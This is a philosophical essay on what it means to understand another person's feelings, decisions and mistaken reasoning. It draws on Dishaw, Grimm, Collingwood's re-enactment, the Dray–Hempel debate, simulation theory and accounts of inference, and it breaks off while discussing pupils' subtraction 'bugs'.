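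Schlimme's approach gives therapists a good reason not to give up on a patient in advance. But a therapist who sees that a delusion makes a man's life feel more secure has found an explanatory reason for the belief, which may not be the man's motivating reason. He doesn't think his wife is an impostor on the grounds that this would be reassuring.

Genetic understanding of a feeling is close to what Bailey (2022), in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, calls humane understanding, the direct apprehension that another person's emotion is intelligible. She argues that it comes only from empathy, by which she means imagining another person's perspective in an emotionally charged way. Suppose a plane passenger is frightened by turbulence. Her neighbour may conclude that her fear is normal because he has read that many people fear turbulence. To have humane understanding, he would have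 to imagine the sudden drop so that it seems dangerous to him too, at least for a moment, and her fear makes sense in that light. He can do this while remaining sure that the plane is safe.

Schramme thinks people can sometimes understand others without empathy, although someone with no capacity for empathy would struggle to understand anyone. He and Bailey may disagree less than it seems, since Bailey's claim is about one kind of understanding, and the neighbour who has only read about turbulence clearly has another kind.

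### Believing someone without understanding her

People can want others to understand their decisions as well as their feelings. In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) asks what this desire is and first distinguishes it from the wish to be believed. For example, Alfred, who has been sober for eight months, comes home from a reception with a wine stain on his clothes because a speaker spilled a drink on him. He says he hasn't been drinking, but his spouse, Louis, doesn't believe him. Alfred may reasonably be hurt, because he wants Louis to believe him.

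Ava has decided to leave a good job after twenty years, and she tells her spouse, Mia. "Noted," says Mia. Ava explains that the work has become dull and repetitive and that she fears she isn't making any difference in the world. Mia replies that she believes Ava and now knows why she is quitting. She responds the same way when Ava says what she finds dull about the job, and again when Ava concludes that leaving is the right thing to do. Mia trusts what Ava says and has no false or insulting beliefs about her. But Ava would naturally feel alone, because Mia hasn't tried to see the decision from Ava's point of view.

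Dishaw considers three accounts of what Ava wants. All three concern particular decisions, feelings and beliefs, not what it takes to understand Ava as a whole person.

According to the first, the Explanatory Model, when we want others to understand us, we want them to understand why we hold our attitudes. To understand why Ava is quitting, Mia must believe the correct explanation and be able to answer "what if" questions about it, as Hills requires.

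Dishaw objects that this is too broad and changes the story to show why. Now Mia says, "I totally get it: you're having a mid-life crisis!" She explains that people of Ava's age tend to report being less satisfied with their lives and often feel the need for a big change. Suppose she is right, and can say quite accurately whether Ava would have quit after ten years instead of twenty, if she had been single, or if it had been summer. Mia then understands why Ava decided to quit, in the sense the Explanatory Model requires. But Ava didn't reason from facts about people of her age, and may feel that Mia isn't really trying to understand her. Mia has explanatory reasons for the decision but has ignored Ava's motivating reasons.

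A defender of the Explanatory Model could require Mia to explain Ava's decision by Ava's own reasons. Mia would then know that Ava is leaving because the work is dull, and could predict that Ava would stay if her employer gave her more varied work. But this may not be enough. Mia could still be like the psychologist who plots every connection among Lincoln's beliefs and desires, able to trace everything back to Ava's dislike of dull work but unable to see what is so bad about dull work.

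### Taking another person's reasons to be good

In a 2016 paper, *How Understanding People Differs from Understanding the Natural World*, Grimm proposed that we can also understand people by regarding their goals as good. As Morales-Carbonell (2021) explains in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, Grimm argues that grasping how a person's beliefs, desires and actions depend on one another is not always enough, because behaviour can be perfectly coherent and still leave us wondering why anyone would want what the person wants. Grimm adapts Anscombe's example of a saucer of mud, imagining someone devoted to collecting such saucers. We could simulate this person's thinking, predict what they will do and "still feel perplexed by the whole project", because we have no sense of how the goal could be worth having.

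Morales-Carbonell replies that judging whether something is desirable may itself be a matter of grasping dependencies. To learn that Sven could want chocolate, we can look at what he has eaten before, note that his sister is like him and loves sweets, or imagine him in a room with a box of chocolates. We can learn what we ourselves could want in much the same ways. Whether something is desirable depends on the thing, the person and the circumstances, so knowing that it is desirable means knowing how these are related. Morales-Carbonell allows an exception for cases where we simply find ourselves wanting the thing.

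I think the exception is what Grimm had in mind. Someone who hates sweet food could collect all the evidence about Sven and his sister, and know for certain that Sven can want chocolate, without seeing what there is to like about it.

Dishaw extends Grimm's proposal about actions to attitudes of every kind and calls the result the Taking Account. On this account, to understand someone's action or attitude is to take their motivating reasons to justify it. Taking a reason to justify something requires more than believing that it does. If Mia accepted on Ava's word that dull work is a good reason to quit, she would believe this without taking it to be so in the required sense.

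Dishaw thinks this account is too narrow because it implies that we can't understand people who disagree with us deeply about what reasons there are, such as our political opponents. Understanding seems most urgent in these cases. A defender of the account might accept that conclusion, but Dishaw also gives a harder case, in which a person doesn't think his own reasons are good.

A young scholar planning his summer has concluded that he ought to spend June with his family. But he keeps thinking of the work he could do if he stayed where he was, and in May he is still undecided. The work is his motivating reason for hesitating, though he may think it is no reason at all to miss June with his family, because he could do everything later in the summer. He might still want someone to understand him. He can't be hoping that they will find his indecision justified, since he doesn't think it is.

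It is less clear that this refutes Grimm. His original claim was that we must see the other person's goal as in some way good, and the scholar surely agrees that getting work done is good in some way. We can likewise understand a political opponent who wants safer streets, and share that goal, while thinking the proposed law is terrible. But this more modest requirement doesn't tell us much about the scholar, since anyone can see that work is worth doing. We want to understand why he feels so driven to do work now that could wait until July.

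### Seeing a reason as good without believing that it is

Dishaw's own view, the Perspectival Account, is that understanding someone's action or attitude means understanding why they did it or hold it by seeing their motivating reasons as justifying reasons. To see a reason this way is to represent it so that it appears to be a good one, even if we don't believe it is, just as a stick half under water looks bent to people who know it is straight.

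Seeing an agent's reasons also takes more than being told what they are. We can learn from a critic that a painting represents the horrors of war and still not see them in it, or learn from a logician that an argument is valid and still not see how its conclusion follows. Similarly, Mia can know that Ava counts dullness as a reason to quit, and even agree that it is one, but still not see it as a reason herself.

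Dishaw's example of someone who understands the young scholar is a wise mentor who has been in the same situation. The mentor no longer thinks professional success is so important, but remembers when it seemed to be. The work the scholar could do in June can therefore appear to the mentor as it does to the scholar, as something terrible to give up, although neither of them thinks it justifies the scholar's indecision.

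This also suggests why Mia's agreement leaves Ava lonely. When Mia believes whatever Ava says, Ava gets her own beliefs back, which Dishaw compares to being by yourself again. If Mia saw Ava's reasons as good, the thought would be Mia's own, and it would also get Ava right. Dishaw thinks it is valuable in itself when another person's own thoughts represent you accurately. Mia can form a belief just by trusting Ava, but trust alone will not make her see dull work as a reason to quit. That difference remains even though one could object that Mia's beliefs are her own too, since nobody can believe something for another person, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records in a debate about testimony.

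The account also requires that the reasons Mia sees as good are the ones that moved Ava. Mia might suddenly see how wonderful it would be for Ava to have time to paint. If Ava has never thought of painting, Mia has found a good reason for the decision but has not understood the decision. In Jaspers's terms, she has only an interpretation.

Seeing a reason as good takes more than imagining that it is good. I can suppose almost anything at will, even that a saucer of mud is well worth having, without the mud looking any more attractive to me. But I can't make a consideration look like a good reason just by deciding to. Morales-Carbonell makes a similar point about "i-desires", which some philosophers think of as pretend desires that don't lead to action. If I can pretend to want anything, the fact that I can pretend to want mud doesn't show that mud is desirable. He suggests that imagining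 ourselves in another person's position can sometimes set off real desires. For example, someone choosing dinner for a friend who has been walking in the snow all day may deliberately imagine coming in from the cold, and then find that the stew looks good without having decided that it should.

Imagination is often how we come to see a reason as good, but it doesn't always work. Memory can fail in the same way. A former smoker may remember wanting a cigarette after every meal and now feel only disgust at the smell. Dishaw says that it is enough to be able to see the other person's reasons as good, and that the mentor can do this by remembering. That seems right if the memory brings back some of the old attraction. If it doesn't, the former smoker knows how things once looked to him much as if he had read it in an old diary.

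### Repugnant reasons and mistaken conclusions

We can see a reason as good without believing that it is good, so Dishaw's account should in principle let us understand people whose reasons we find repugnant. Grimm discusses the Romans who bought slaves at Ephesus. He quotes a television series in which the classicist Mary Beard guesses that they thought they were doing their shopping. They might have wanted a gardener or a tutor for their child, and worried about being cheated. Beard says we have to try to get into their mindset if we want to "understand rather than just deplore" what happened there.

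Some of these reasons are easy to see as good. If a man knows Greek and costs less than the others, that is a reason to choose him as a tutor, and it would be a reason today if he were applying for a job. It is harder to see how a buyer could look at him and not see a reason to leave him alone. That part of the buyer's outlook resembles what Grimm, borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, calls the "for granteds", the assumptions of a culture that its members hardly notice. Dishaw's account concentrates on the reasons that moved a person, and this was not one of them, so the account needs some addition here. To see the purchase as the buyer did, we have to see its advantages as reasons and also stop noticing the objections to it.

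Schramme discusses the philosophers L. A. Paul, Monika Betzler and Simon Keller, who warn that we may come to share a corrupt outlook by empathising with it. Schramme replies that empathy alone can't do this, because we would also have to judge the outlook to be right. The example of a stick in water supports this reply up to a point, since the stick keeps looking bent and we still believe it is straight. But most of us have known about refraction since school. Someone who spends months seeing a racist's reasons as good may have no equally firm knowledge to rely on, especially if the reasons appeal to something they already half believe.

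Most of us may also be unable to see some reasons as good at all. If a torturer's only reason is that his victim will suffer, I could perhaps explain his actions by his upbringing and predict what he will do next, yet his reason may still look to me like a reason to stop. Dishaw's account implies that I don't understand him, and this seems to be what people mean when they say they don't understand someone like that.

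Even when we can see someone's reasons as good, we may want more than that. In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, O'Brien argues that readers of Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction can gain a specific kind of understanding of her subjects' actions only by rationally evaluating their reasons. A reader who saw the slave buyer's purchase exactly as he did would miss what was wrong with it. This doesn't contradict Dishaw, since the mentor in Dishaw's example sees the scholar's reasons as good while knowing that they aren't.

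Dishaw intends the account to cover beliefs as well as decisions, but Grimm's original version fits beliefs less easily because it is about goals. The pupil who thinks that 0.45 is greater than 0.6 wants to circle the larger number, as her teacher would, so there is no unfamiliar desire for the teacher to share. But her reason is that 45 is greater than 6, and the teacher could perhaps see that as supporting her answer.

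When the mentor sees the attraction of working in June, the work really is worth something, and the scholar misjudges how much it should count in this decision. But the pupil's consideration doesn't support her conclusion at all. To see it as a reason, the teacher has to represent support where there is none, so the teacher's case is more like the bent stick than like the mentor's memories.

This does happen with conclusions, so the Perspectival Account can apply to them. Suppose that a fair roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green has come up red five times in a row. The chance of black on the next spin is still 18 in 37, but many people who know this still feel that black is due. They are in a good position to understand a gambler who bets on black for that reason, and like the scholar, they need not trust the consideration that pulls at them. Dishaw doesn't explain how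 someone who feels no such pull could come to see a bad argument as a good one.

### Recognising another perspective as valid

Schramme's proposal is less demanding. He holds that understanding other people means recognising the epistemic validity of their perspective, and that minimal understanding requires us only to appreciate that perspective, not to endorse it. He thinks we can understand slave-owning Englishmen of the late eighteenth century, since their reasons are not hard to appreciate in context. On his view, failures of understanding are nearly always temporary, and people can usually overcome them with time, effort and conversation. He is even hopeful about Geiger's patient, who might become intelligible to someone who interacted with him instead of only watching.

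Schramme and Dishaw agree that understanding someone takes more than having correct beliefs about them, and that it doesn't require agreeing with them. They differ over the person who wants a saucer of mud. Schramme says that I minimally understand this person if I see their desire as a valid perspective, and that I don't need to imagine wanting the mud myself. On Dishaw's account, I would have to see something good about having it.

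It is hard to tell what "valid" adds here. It might mean that the perspective is real and deserves attention. I can grant that to someone who wants a saucer of mud, but Mia could also grant it to Ava when she says "Noted", and Ava would be no better off. Schramme also describes understanding as "seeing the point" of another's perspective. Mia doesn't do that, which would explain what is missing. But by that standard I don't understand the person who wants the mud either, because I can't see the point of having it.

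Schramme could reasonably reply that he is describing only a minimum, and that Ava wants more from her spouse than she would from a stranger. A minimum can still be useful. He discusses complaints of sexual harassment that people long ignored, partly because they didn't understand what the women had experienced. Listeners could have treated these experiences as worthy of attention without agreeing that harassment had taken place, and that would have been a start. But someone can take a complaint or a pupil's answer about decimals seriously before seeing any of the reasons for it.

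## Thinking another's thoughts again

A teacher who takes a pupil's answer about decimals seriously still has to find out why the pupil thought it was right. The best-known account of how to do this comes from the philosophy of history. In *The Idea of History* (1946), Collingwood argues that we discover what other people thought by thinking it again for ourselves, which he calls re-enactment. He applies this to Caesar and Plato, but also to a friend who writes us a letter and a stranger who crosses the street.

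Collingwood was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain, and Boucher (2023), in *‘The Idea of History’ Revisited*, connects his philosophy with his archaeology. Suppose an archaeologist digs up a lump of iron with a sharp edge. It might be somebody's answer to the question of what would best cut wood for the fire, and the archaeologist doesn't know what he has found until he works out that question. Collingwood treats laws and books in much the same way.

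### An edict and a philosopher

Collingwood's first example is a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman laws. If the historian can only read and translate the words, he has what Collingwood calls philological knowledge, which is close to what a listener has after only parsing a speaker's words. For historical knowledge, he must picture the situation the emperor was trying to deal with, as the emperor saw it. He must then consider what could be done about it, as if the situation were his own, and see the reasons for choosing one course over another. In doing so he goes through the process by which the emperor reached his decision.

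Collingwood doesn't say which edict he has in mind, but a law of Constantine's from 332 fits his description well. It orders anyone found with another landowner's tenant farmer to send the man back and pay the tax due on him for the time he was away. A student could translate this correctly without knowing why an emperor would care where a farmer lives. The law begins to make sense once he learns that the tax depended on the people registered on each estate, so the treasury could lose money when they left. The emperor could have lowered the tax, counted everyone again or kept the tenants where they were. A historian who works through these options can see why keeping the tenants in place appealed to a government that needed money, even if he finds the law cruel.

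The second example is a passage by an ancient philosopher. Again the historian must know the language well enough to construe the sentences. He must also find out what problem the philosopher was trying to solve, think it through for himself, and see what solutions were possible and why the philosopher chose this one.

Boucher reads re-enactment as both a method for historians to use on their evidence and a condition of understanding. The condition is that historians who understand the people they study have thought broadly the same thoughts as those people. This second claim is stronger. A historian who guessed Constantine's reasoning by luck, or followed it in a colleague's book, would have rethought it without using the method.

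### Whether two people can think the same thought

Collingwood insists that the historian's thought can be the same act of thought as the original, not just one like it. His example is Euclid's theorem that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. He imagines an objector who agrees that Euclid and I think the same thing, but says that we perform two separate acts of thinking it, because we are different people at different times, and so my act is only a copy of Euclid's.

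Collingwood's reply starts with a single thinker. Suppose I think "the angles are equal" for five seconds. If acts of thought are items we can count, the objector should be able to say how many I have performed, but five, ten and twenty are all arbitrary answers. So there is one act, which lasts five seconds. Now suppose my attention wanders for three seconds before I return to the triangle. Collingwood says I have revived the same act, because time also passed between the first second and the fifth without making two acts. If a gap of three seconds makes no difference, a gap of two thousand years shouldn't either. He then asks why, if one act can occur twice in different contexts within my mind, it can't occur in two different minds.

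The weak point in Collingwood's argument is the three-second gap. If a singer holds a note for five seconds, it would be silly to ask how many notes she has sung. But if she stops for three seconds and then sings it again, she has sung it twice. Thinking may differ from singing, but Collingwood needs to show that it does. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, says that other philosophers have mostly ignored this claim and that almost all who discussed it rejected it. Robson defends it. He thinks that if an act of thought can persist through time as a continuing thing does, Harold in his study on Thursday might have exactly the act of thought that Carol had in the library on Wednesday.

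Collingwood also argues that the objector can't say Euclid's act differs from mine without comparing them. To compare them he would have to know Euclid's act, and Collingwood thinks we can know an act of thinking only by performing it. Anyone who denies that we can perform another person's act of thinking must conclude that we know no thoughts but our own. This probably won't persuade the objector, who can reply that a good copy tells him enough about the original.

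A more modest version of the claim is easier to accept. Sandis points out in *Period and Place* that Collingwood takes a thought process to be a process of reasoning, and two people can surely reason in exactly the same way. Collingwood describes reading Plato's argument in the *Theaetetus* against the view that knowledge is merely sensation. He doesn't know whose doctrines Plato was attacking, and he comes to the argument from modern debates. But if he argues it through for himself, from the same premises to the same conclusion, he is going through Plato's argument. That seems to be all we need to see why Plato drew his conclusion, whether we count Plato's act of thought and Collingwood's as one or two.

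Collingwood says that nobody can re-enact feelings. We can't smell the flowers in Epicurus's garden or relive Archimedes' triumph when he discovered specific gravity in his bath, but we can think what they thought. A historian can therefore re-enact Archimedes' reasoning without feeling his triumph, which makes re-enactment different from the emotionally charged imagining that Bailey calls empathy.

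The imaginary objector also asks how I can know that a thought was Euclid's if it becomes mine when I think it. Collingwood agrees that thinking what someone else once thought doesn't make anyone a historian, since a schoolgirl can prove the theorem without having heard of Euclid. The historian must also know whose thought he is rethinking, and he learns this from evidence. Collingwood compares him to someone writing an autobiography. Politicians remember the emotions of a crisis well, he says, but they tend to credit their younger selves with ideas they had later. They can check their memories against a letter they wrote at the time, and a historian can do the same for another person. This is a sensible answer, but it implies that successfully following a train of thought never shows by itself that anyone else followed it.

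Rethinking a thought also involves judging it. According to *The Idea of History*, a historian rethinks Plato's argument in the context of his own knowledge, so he can't help criticising it and correcting the mistakes he finds. Collingwood thought it a complete error to suppose that historians only establish what Plato thought and leave others to decide whether it was true. Even if the historian knows how to refute the argument, he performs the same act of thought as Plato when he follows it. Sandis compares this to the ancient sceptics' practice of holding a belief without assenting to it.

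Something like this must be possible if we can see a reason as good without believing that it is. But Collingwood's examples are mostly of capable people solving real problems. It is harder to follow a bad argument closely enough to see its appeal while knowing what is wrong with it, and he says little about how to do that.

### Reasons that fit and reasons that moved the agent

The German-American philosopher Carl Hempel (1905–1997) thought that re-enactment explained nothing. For him, explaining an event meant showing that general laws would lead us to expect it. Imagining ourselves in another person's place could suggest a law to test, but the explanation depended on whether the law was true. Imagining this wasn't necessary either, since a historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain some of the ruler's actions from what psychologists know about paranoia.

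William Dray, a Canadian philosopher, defended a version of Collingwood's view in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). He used an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV of France withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688. This left William of Orange free to invade England, and Trevelyan called it the greatest mistake of Louis's life. But Louis had calculated that William's landing would cause civil war and long troubles in England, and that France could meanwhile conquer Europe at leisure. Given what Louis expected, leaving William alone was a clever move.

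Dray called this a rational explanation. It shows that what Louis did was "the thing to have done" given his reasons, not that people generally do such things. The reasons need not be good ones by the historian's standards. Dray described a scale that begins with actions we would have performed ourselves. To understand actions further along it, we have to add facts about the agent's unusual circumstances, then false beliefs, then purposes we don't share, and finally peculiar principles. We can stop adding once we can work through the agent's calculation and see that it leads to the action. Recording the reasons Louis gave would not be enough.

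Dray also noticed that advice to put ourselves in the agent's position is ambiguous. It can mean that this is the only way to find out why he acted, or that it is the only way to understand why. Hempel's objection concerns the first claim. Dray was making the second, and he accepted that historians find things out from dispatches, letters and speeches. A historian who could predict Louis's behaviour from a law, but couldn't see the point of that behaviour, would still not fully understand it.

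Hempel replied that Dray's explanations have a gap in them. Suppose Louis was in a certain situation, and in that situation the reasonable thing was to leave William alone. That gives us grounds to believe it would have been reasonable for Louis to do so, but no grounds to believe that he did, because people often fail to do what is reasonable. Hempel filled the gap with two further claims:

1. Louis was in a situation of type C.
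2. Louis was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X.
4. So Louis did X.

The third line describes how rational agents behave, so it looks like a general law, and the explanation again has the form Hempel wanted. To defend it, we would have to show that Louis was disposed to act this way. It would not matter whether the action really was the thing to do.

He also doubted that every situation has one action that is the thing to do. You might, for example, have to draw a ball from one of two urns. The first contains platinum and lead balls and the second contains gold and silver ones, in unknown proportions. Platinum is worth 1,000 to you, gold 100, silver 10 and lead 1. A cautious person would draw from the second urn, where the worst result is silver, while an optimist would choose the first in the hope of platinum. Both have a reason for their choice,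 and neither is obviously mistaken.

That example may trouble Hempel as much as Dray. If reasonable people can choose either urn, there is no law about which one any rational agent will choose. Hempel could add the person's caution to the description of the situation, but Dray could also add it to the calculation. *Explaining the Explainers* raises a related difficulty, using the example of Thomas Becket, who changed his way of life when he became Archbishop of Canterbury. It is hard to see how Hempel's scheme could explain this change, because people can revise or reject the rules they have been trying to live by.

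Still, Hempel was right that showing an action to be reasonable doesn't show why it happened. Davidson made the same point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which named Dray among its targets. In the central passage, quoted in Speaks's *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (2004), Davidson observes that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, and "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it." For Davidson, the agent's reason consists of a desire or other favourable attitude and a belief that the action will serve it, and these explain the action only if they caused it.

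Trevelyan says that Louis was also vexed with James II, the English king, who had just refused his help. Perhaps Louis abandoned James out of irritation, and believed the clever calculation but did not act on it. A historian could then work through the calculation, see its force and find a reason that Louis had, but miss his motivating reason.

Davidson later acknowledged that causation isn't quite enough either. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they would justify, but he didn't let go for that reason, or intentionally at all. Davidson therefore had to add that the reason must cause the action in the right way, which has proved hard to specify.

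Some philosophers think they can answer Davidson without appealing to causes. George Wilson and Scott Sehon, for example, hold that an agent's reason is the goal towards which she directs her action, and that we identify it partly by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. If Louis would have left William alone even had James been grateful and obliging, that suggests the calculation was his reason. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that such replies meet Davidson's challenge, but offers a new argument for causes. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons had no causal influence on them. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, agrees that Davidson had an important insight, which he took from Hempel, but thinks it led later philosophers to neglect useful distinctions made by the writers Davidson attacked.

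Historians don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the reason must be the one the agent acted on. The question about a more obliging James is a good test of that on either view. Historians can re-enact a line of reasoning to learn what it would look like from the inside, and they may be able to learn from Louis's letters whether he reasoned that way.

### Using one's own mind as a model

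Since 1986, when Jane Heal and Robert Gordon each published an influential paper, philosophers and psychologists have argued about how we explain and predict what other people do in everyday life. Heal (2009) describes the two sides in *Simulation, Theory and Content*. "Theory theorists" say that we use a theory about minds, which we may never have put into words. "Simulationists" say that we have no such theory, or none complete enough for the job, and that we simulate other people instead. When I simulate you, I use my own mind as a model of yours, much as an engineer might test a small aeroplane in a wind tunnel to learn about a large one.

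Heal's argument for simulation starts from the fact that almost anything can be relevant to anything else. Suppose Nadia, in Leeds, has to meet her brother's flight at six, and she sets off an hour later than planned because she has heard about fog in Madrid. Her neighbour understands at once. The brother is flying from Madrid, fog delays planes, and people don't like waiting in airports. But no theory of the mind contains a rule that fog in Spain affects when people in Yorkshire leave home. And the connection would disappear if the brother had changed planes in Paris that morning, or if Nadia didn't mind waiting.

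A theory that covered such cases would have to specify, for every combination of beliefs, which of them bear on which questions. Its subject matter would include planes, weather, brothers and everything else people can think about, and Heal argues that nobody could write it. The neighbour doesn't need such a theory because he can think about the journey himself. He considers fog and flights, not Nadia's mental states, and reaches the same conclusion she did. Heal calls this co-cognition. It is much like what Collingwood asks of the historian of philosophy, who must think about the philosopher's problem.

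A theory theorist could reply that the neighbour uses one simple psychological rule, that people tend to draw the conclusions their beliefs support. But to apply the rule, he has to use his own judgement about what Nadia's beliefs support. So this reply concedes most of what Heal wants. It also suggests that the two sides might not really disagree. If "theory" means anything inside us that lets us get the right answers, then a mind used as a model is a theory too. Heal takes this possibility seriously in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* and says that avoiding it requires framing the dispute carefully.

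Karsten Stueber's *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006) accepts both methods. In simple cases, such as recognising that someone is angry, we may need only what Stueber calls basic empathy. To explain people's actions in complicated social situations, we also need theoretical information about how mental states relate to one another and to behaviour. But he argues that two features of thoughts make "re-enactive empathy" indispensable.

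The first is that a thought counts as a reason only in the context of other thoughts, which is close to Heal's point. The second is that some thoughts are essentially about oneself, or about here and now. A man at a concert hears that the person in seat 14 has won a prize, but stays seated until he realises that he is in seat 14. The news had not changed, but it gave him a reason to stand up only once he could think of it as about himself. To understand why he stood up, we have to consider how things look to someone who can think "I am the person in seat 14".

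Some critics reply that Stueber pays too little attention to what emotions feel like. If a man kicks his car because it won't start, we may find no reasoning to re-enact, yet most drivers will understand him.

### The lottery tickets

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used the quirks that people's minds share to test the idea that we predict each other's choices by simulation. In the version they criticised, I pretend to have your beliefs and desires, let my own decision-making work on them, and treat the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. If your decision-making has a strange bias, mine probably has it too, so I should predict the biased choice even if I don't know that the bias exists. But if I used a theory that left out the bias, I would get the prediction wrong.

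In 1992, Stich and Nichols took their main example from a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer. Office workers bought lottery tickets for $1 each. Some chose their own ticket, and the experimenter handed one to each of the others. Before the draw, the experimenter asked each person how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Stich and Nichols argued that people who hear about the experiment don't expect a difference like this, so they can't be simulating the ticket holders.

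Simulationists replied that the people making the predictions had heard only a short description of the experiment, whereas the workers had handled the tickets, picked one out and then owned it for some time. A model gives the wrong answer if we feed it the wrong information, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that we aren't using a model. The psychologist Anton Kühberger and colleagues also reported in 1995 that they had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, which would make a failure to predict it less surprising.

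The first reply can explain away almost any failure. If simulation works only when we imagine a situation in exactly the right detail, and we find out whether we did so by checking the prediction, no experiment of this kind could count against it. Stich and Nichols accept that such failures are not decisive, and that some things people call simulation clearly happen, such as putting ourselves in the actual situation and seeing what we do. But they think that defenders of simulation that relies on pretending still need to explain the evidence.

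Heal replied by limiting the claim. She holds that we use our own minds to follow other people's reasoning, and she doesn't need to claim that we can reproduce every influence on a choice. For example, nobody would expect to learn how alcohol affects a driver by thinking about the road. If choosing a ticket raises the price people ask for it through something other than their reasons, Langer's result is not evidence against her view.

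Stich and Nichols call this restriction unprincipled. That seems too harsh, since Heal's argument was always about how one thought bears on another. But the restriction has a drawback, because we often can't tell beforehand whether reasoning produced a choice. The person who predicts equal prices for the tickets has thought about the lottery correctly but wrongly assumes that the ticket holders were doing the same.

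### A mind enough like one's own

Heal's neighbour can stand in for Nadia because the two treat the same things as relevant. Collingwood makes a similar assumption about historians. Even when we have a philosopher's works, he says, we need "an experience sufficiently like his own" for the philosopher's thoughts to find a place in ours.

Collingwood can't mean that we must have had the same experiences, because then nobody could understand Constantine. In his example from Plato, he knows nothing of the debate that produced the argument, but he knows a modern debate in which the argument makes sense. Likewise, a historian who has never governed anything may have worried about money and considered unpleasant ways of getting it. Collingwood also thinks the effort of studying people can itself make us able to think as they did. Sandis reads both Collingwood and Wittgenstein as holding that the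 obstacles to sharing another person's thoughts, however large, are never obstacles in principle.

Dray's account suggests how to proceed when we don't know how similar the other person is to us. We begin with our own beliefs, purposes and principles, and replace them one at a time when the evidence shows that the agent's were different. This is a reasonable way to study Disraeli, because most of ours will match his. The method becomes less reliable as we make more replacements, because we have to judge how each new belief would affect the others without holding it ourselves.

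Collingwood says that when historians find a period unintelligible and call it a dark age, they tell us nothing about the age, only that they are unable to rethink the thoughts on which its life depended. This is a good rule for historians, who give up too early more often than too late. But it can't always be true, because there may be no thought to rethink. Someone who can't see why a woman would ask $8.67 for a $1 lottery ticket may have overlooked how much she would regret selling a winning ticket she had picked herself, or she may have had no reason at all.

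## Making sense of a mistaken argument

The pupil who says that 0.45 is greater than 0.6 because 45 is greater than 6 has a reason, and anyone can agree that 45 is greater than 6. Her step from there to the conclusion is harder to follow, because it is a bad step.

### Why a bad inference is still an inference

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) described inferring as making a judgement because we know other truths that justify it. Read strictly, this excludes mistaken inferences, where a premise is false or doesn't justify the conclusion. Boghossian amended the description to include them. In his version, which Wright (2012) quotes, a person infers q from p when she judges that q because she takes the presumed truth of p to support q. Boghossian calls this requirement the taking condition. The pupil meets it if she takes the comparison of 45 with 6 to support her answer, even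 though it doesn't.

Wright objects that the formula describes only one kind of inference, coming to a conclusion. People also infer from things they merely suppose, or even think false, as when they look for an absurd consequence to refute a claim. Interpreters depend on this ability. A historian who thinks Louis XIV was wrong about England, for example, can still work out what followed from his expectations.

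It is also unclear what taking is. Boghossian notes that in quick inferences, such as from rain to wet streets, the thinker does not seem to have a separate thought that the premise supports the conclusion. Philosophers who believe there is a thought connecting premises to conclusion disagree about its content. In *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, Nes lists three proposals: that the premises are good reasons for the conclusion, that they support it, or that they imply it. The last seems too strong for a gambler who bets on black after five reds, since he knows he may lose.

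*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition as a test that every account of inference must pass. It proposes instead that a good account, whether or not it mentions taking, should explain a paradox similar to one that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", though both halves could be true. It would also be very odd to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so."

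In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the mind has built-in rules that apply to thoughts because of their structure, and that the simplest inferences are transitions guided by such a rule. The thinker need not reflect on the rule or be conscious of it. Cameron Buckner's account is even less demanding, because he thinks an inference can be a judgement that the present case is like earlier ones. He describes African lions that do not normally hunt giraffes but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed, where it cannot kick.

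Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that all three accounts of inference allow for bad inferences. Someone who wrongly takes a premise to support a conclusion has still taken it to do so, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. A built-in rule could be a bad one, such as one that leads from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained". And a lioness might judge that last night's storm has left enough sand to trap a giraffe when the layer is slightly too thin. They add that a teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

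This is convincing for mistakes that a person makes systematically, but less clear for slips, in which a distracted person departs from a rule she normally follows. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that on the rule-based view a slip may not be an inference at all, though only a mind with inference rules could make such a slip. So an interpreter looking for the reasoning behind an error must first ask whether the error was a slip.

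We can make any invalid argument valid by adding a premise. The pupil's argument becomes valid if we assume she believes that a decimal is greater when its digits make a greater whole number. Her mistake is then a false belief, like Othello's, and we can suppose a false belief at will. Adding a premise is often a useful first step, but we still have to explain why anyone would believe it, and the pupil may never have thought it. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that if every step in an argument needed a further premise that the step is good, nobody would ever reach a conclusion. At some point a reasoner moves from one thought to the next without such a premise, and the interpreter has to find out why that move seemed natural.

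### Taking the smaller digit from the larger

A pupil writes 226 as the answer to 352 − 138, but the correct answer is 214. She might have been careless, but she might also have taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top. That gives 8 − 2 = 6, 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 1 = 2.

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of errors like this one (summarised in Schoenfeld, 1982, in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*). They borrowed the word "bug" from programming for a small fault in a procedure that otherwise works. A pupil with a bug gets many answers right and the others wrong in a regular way.

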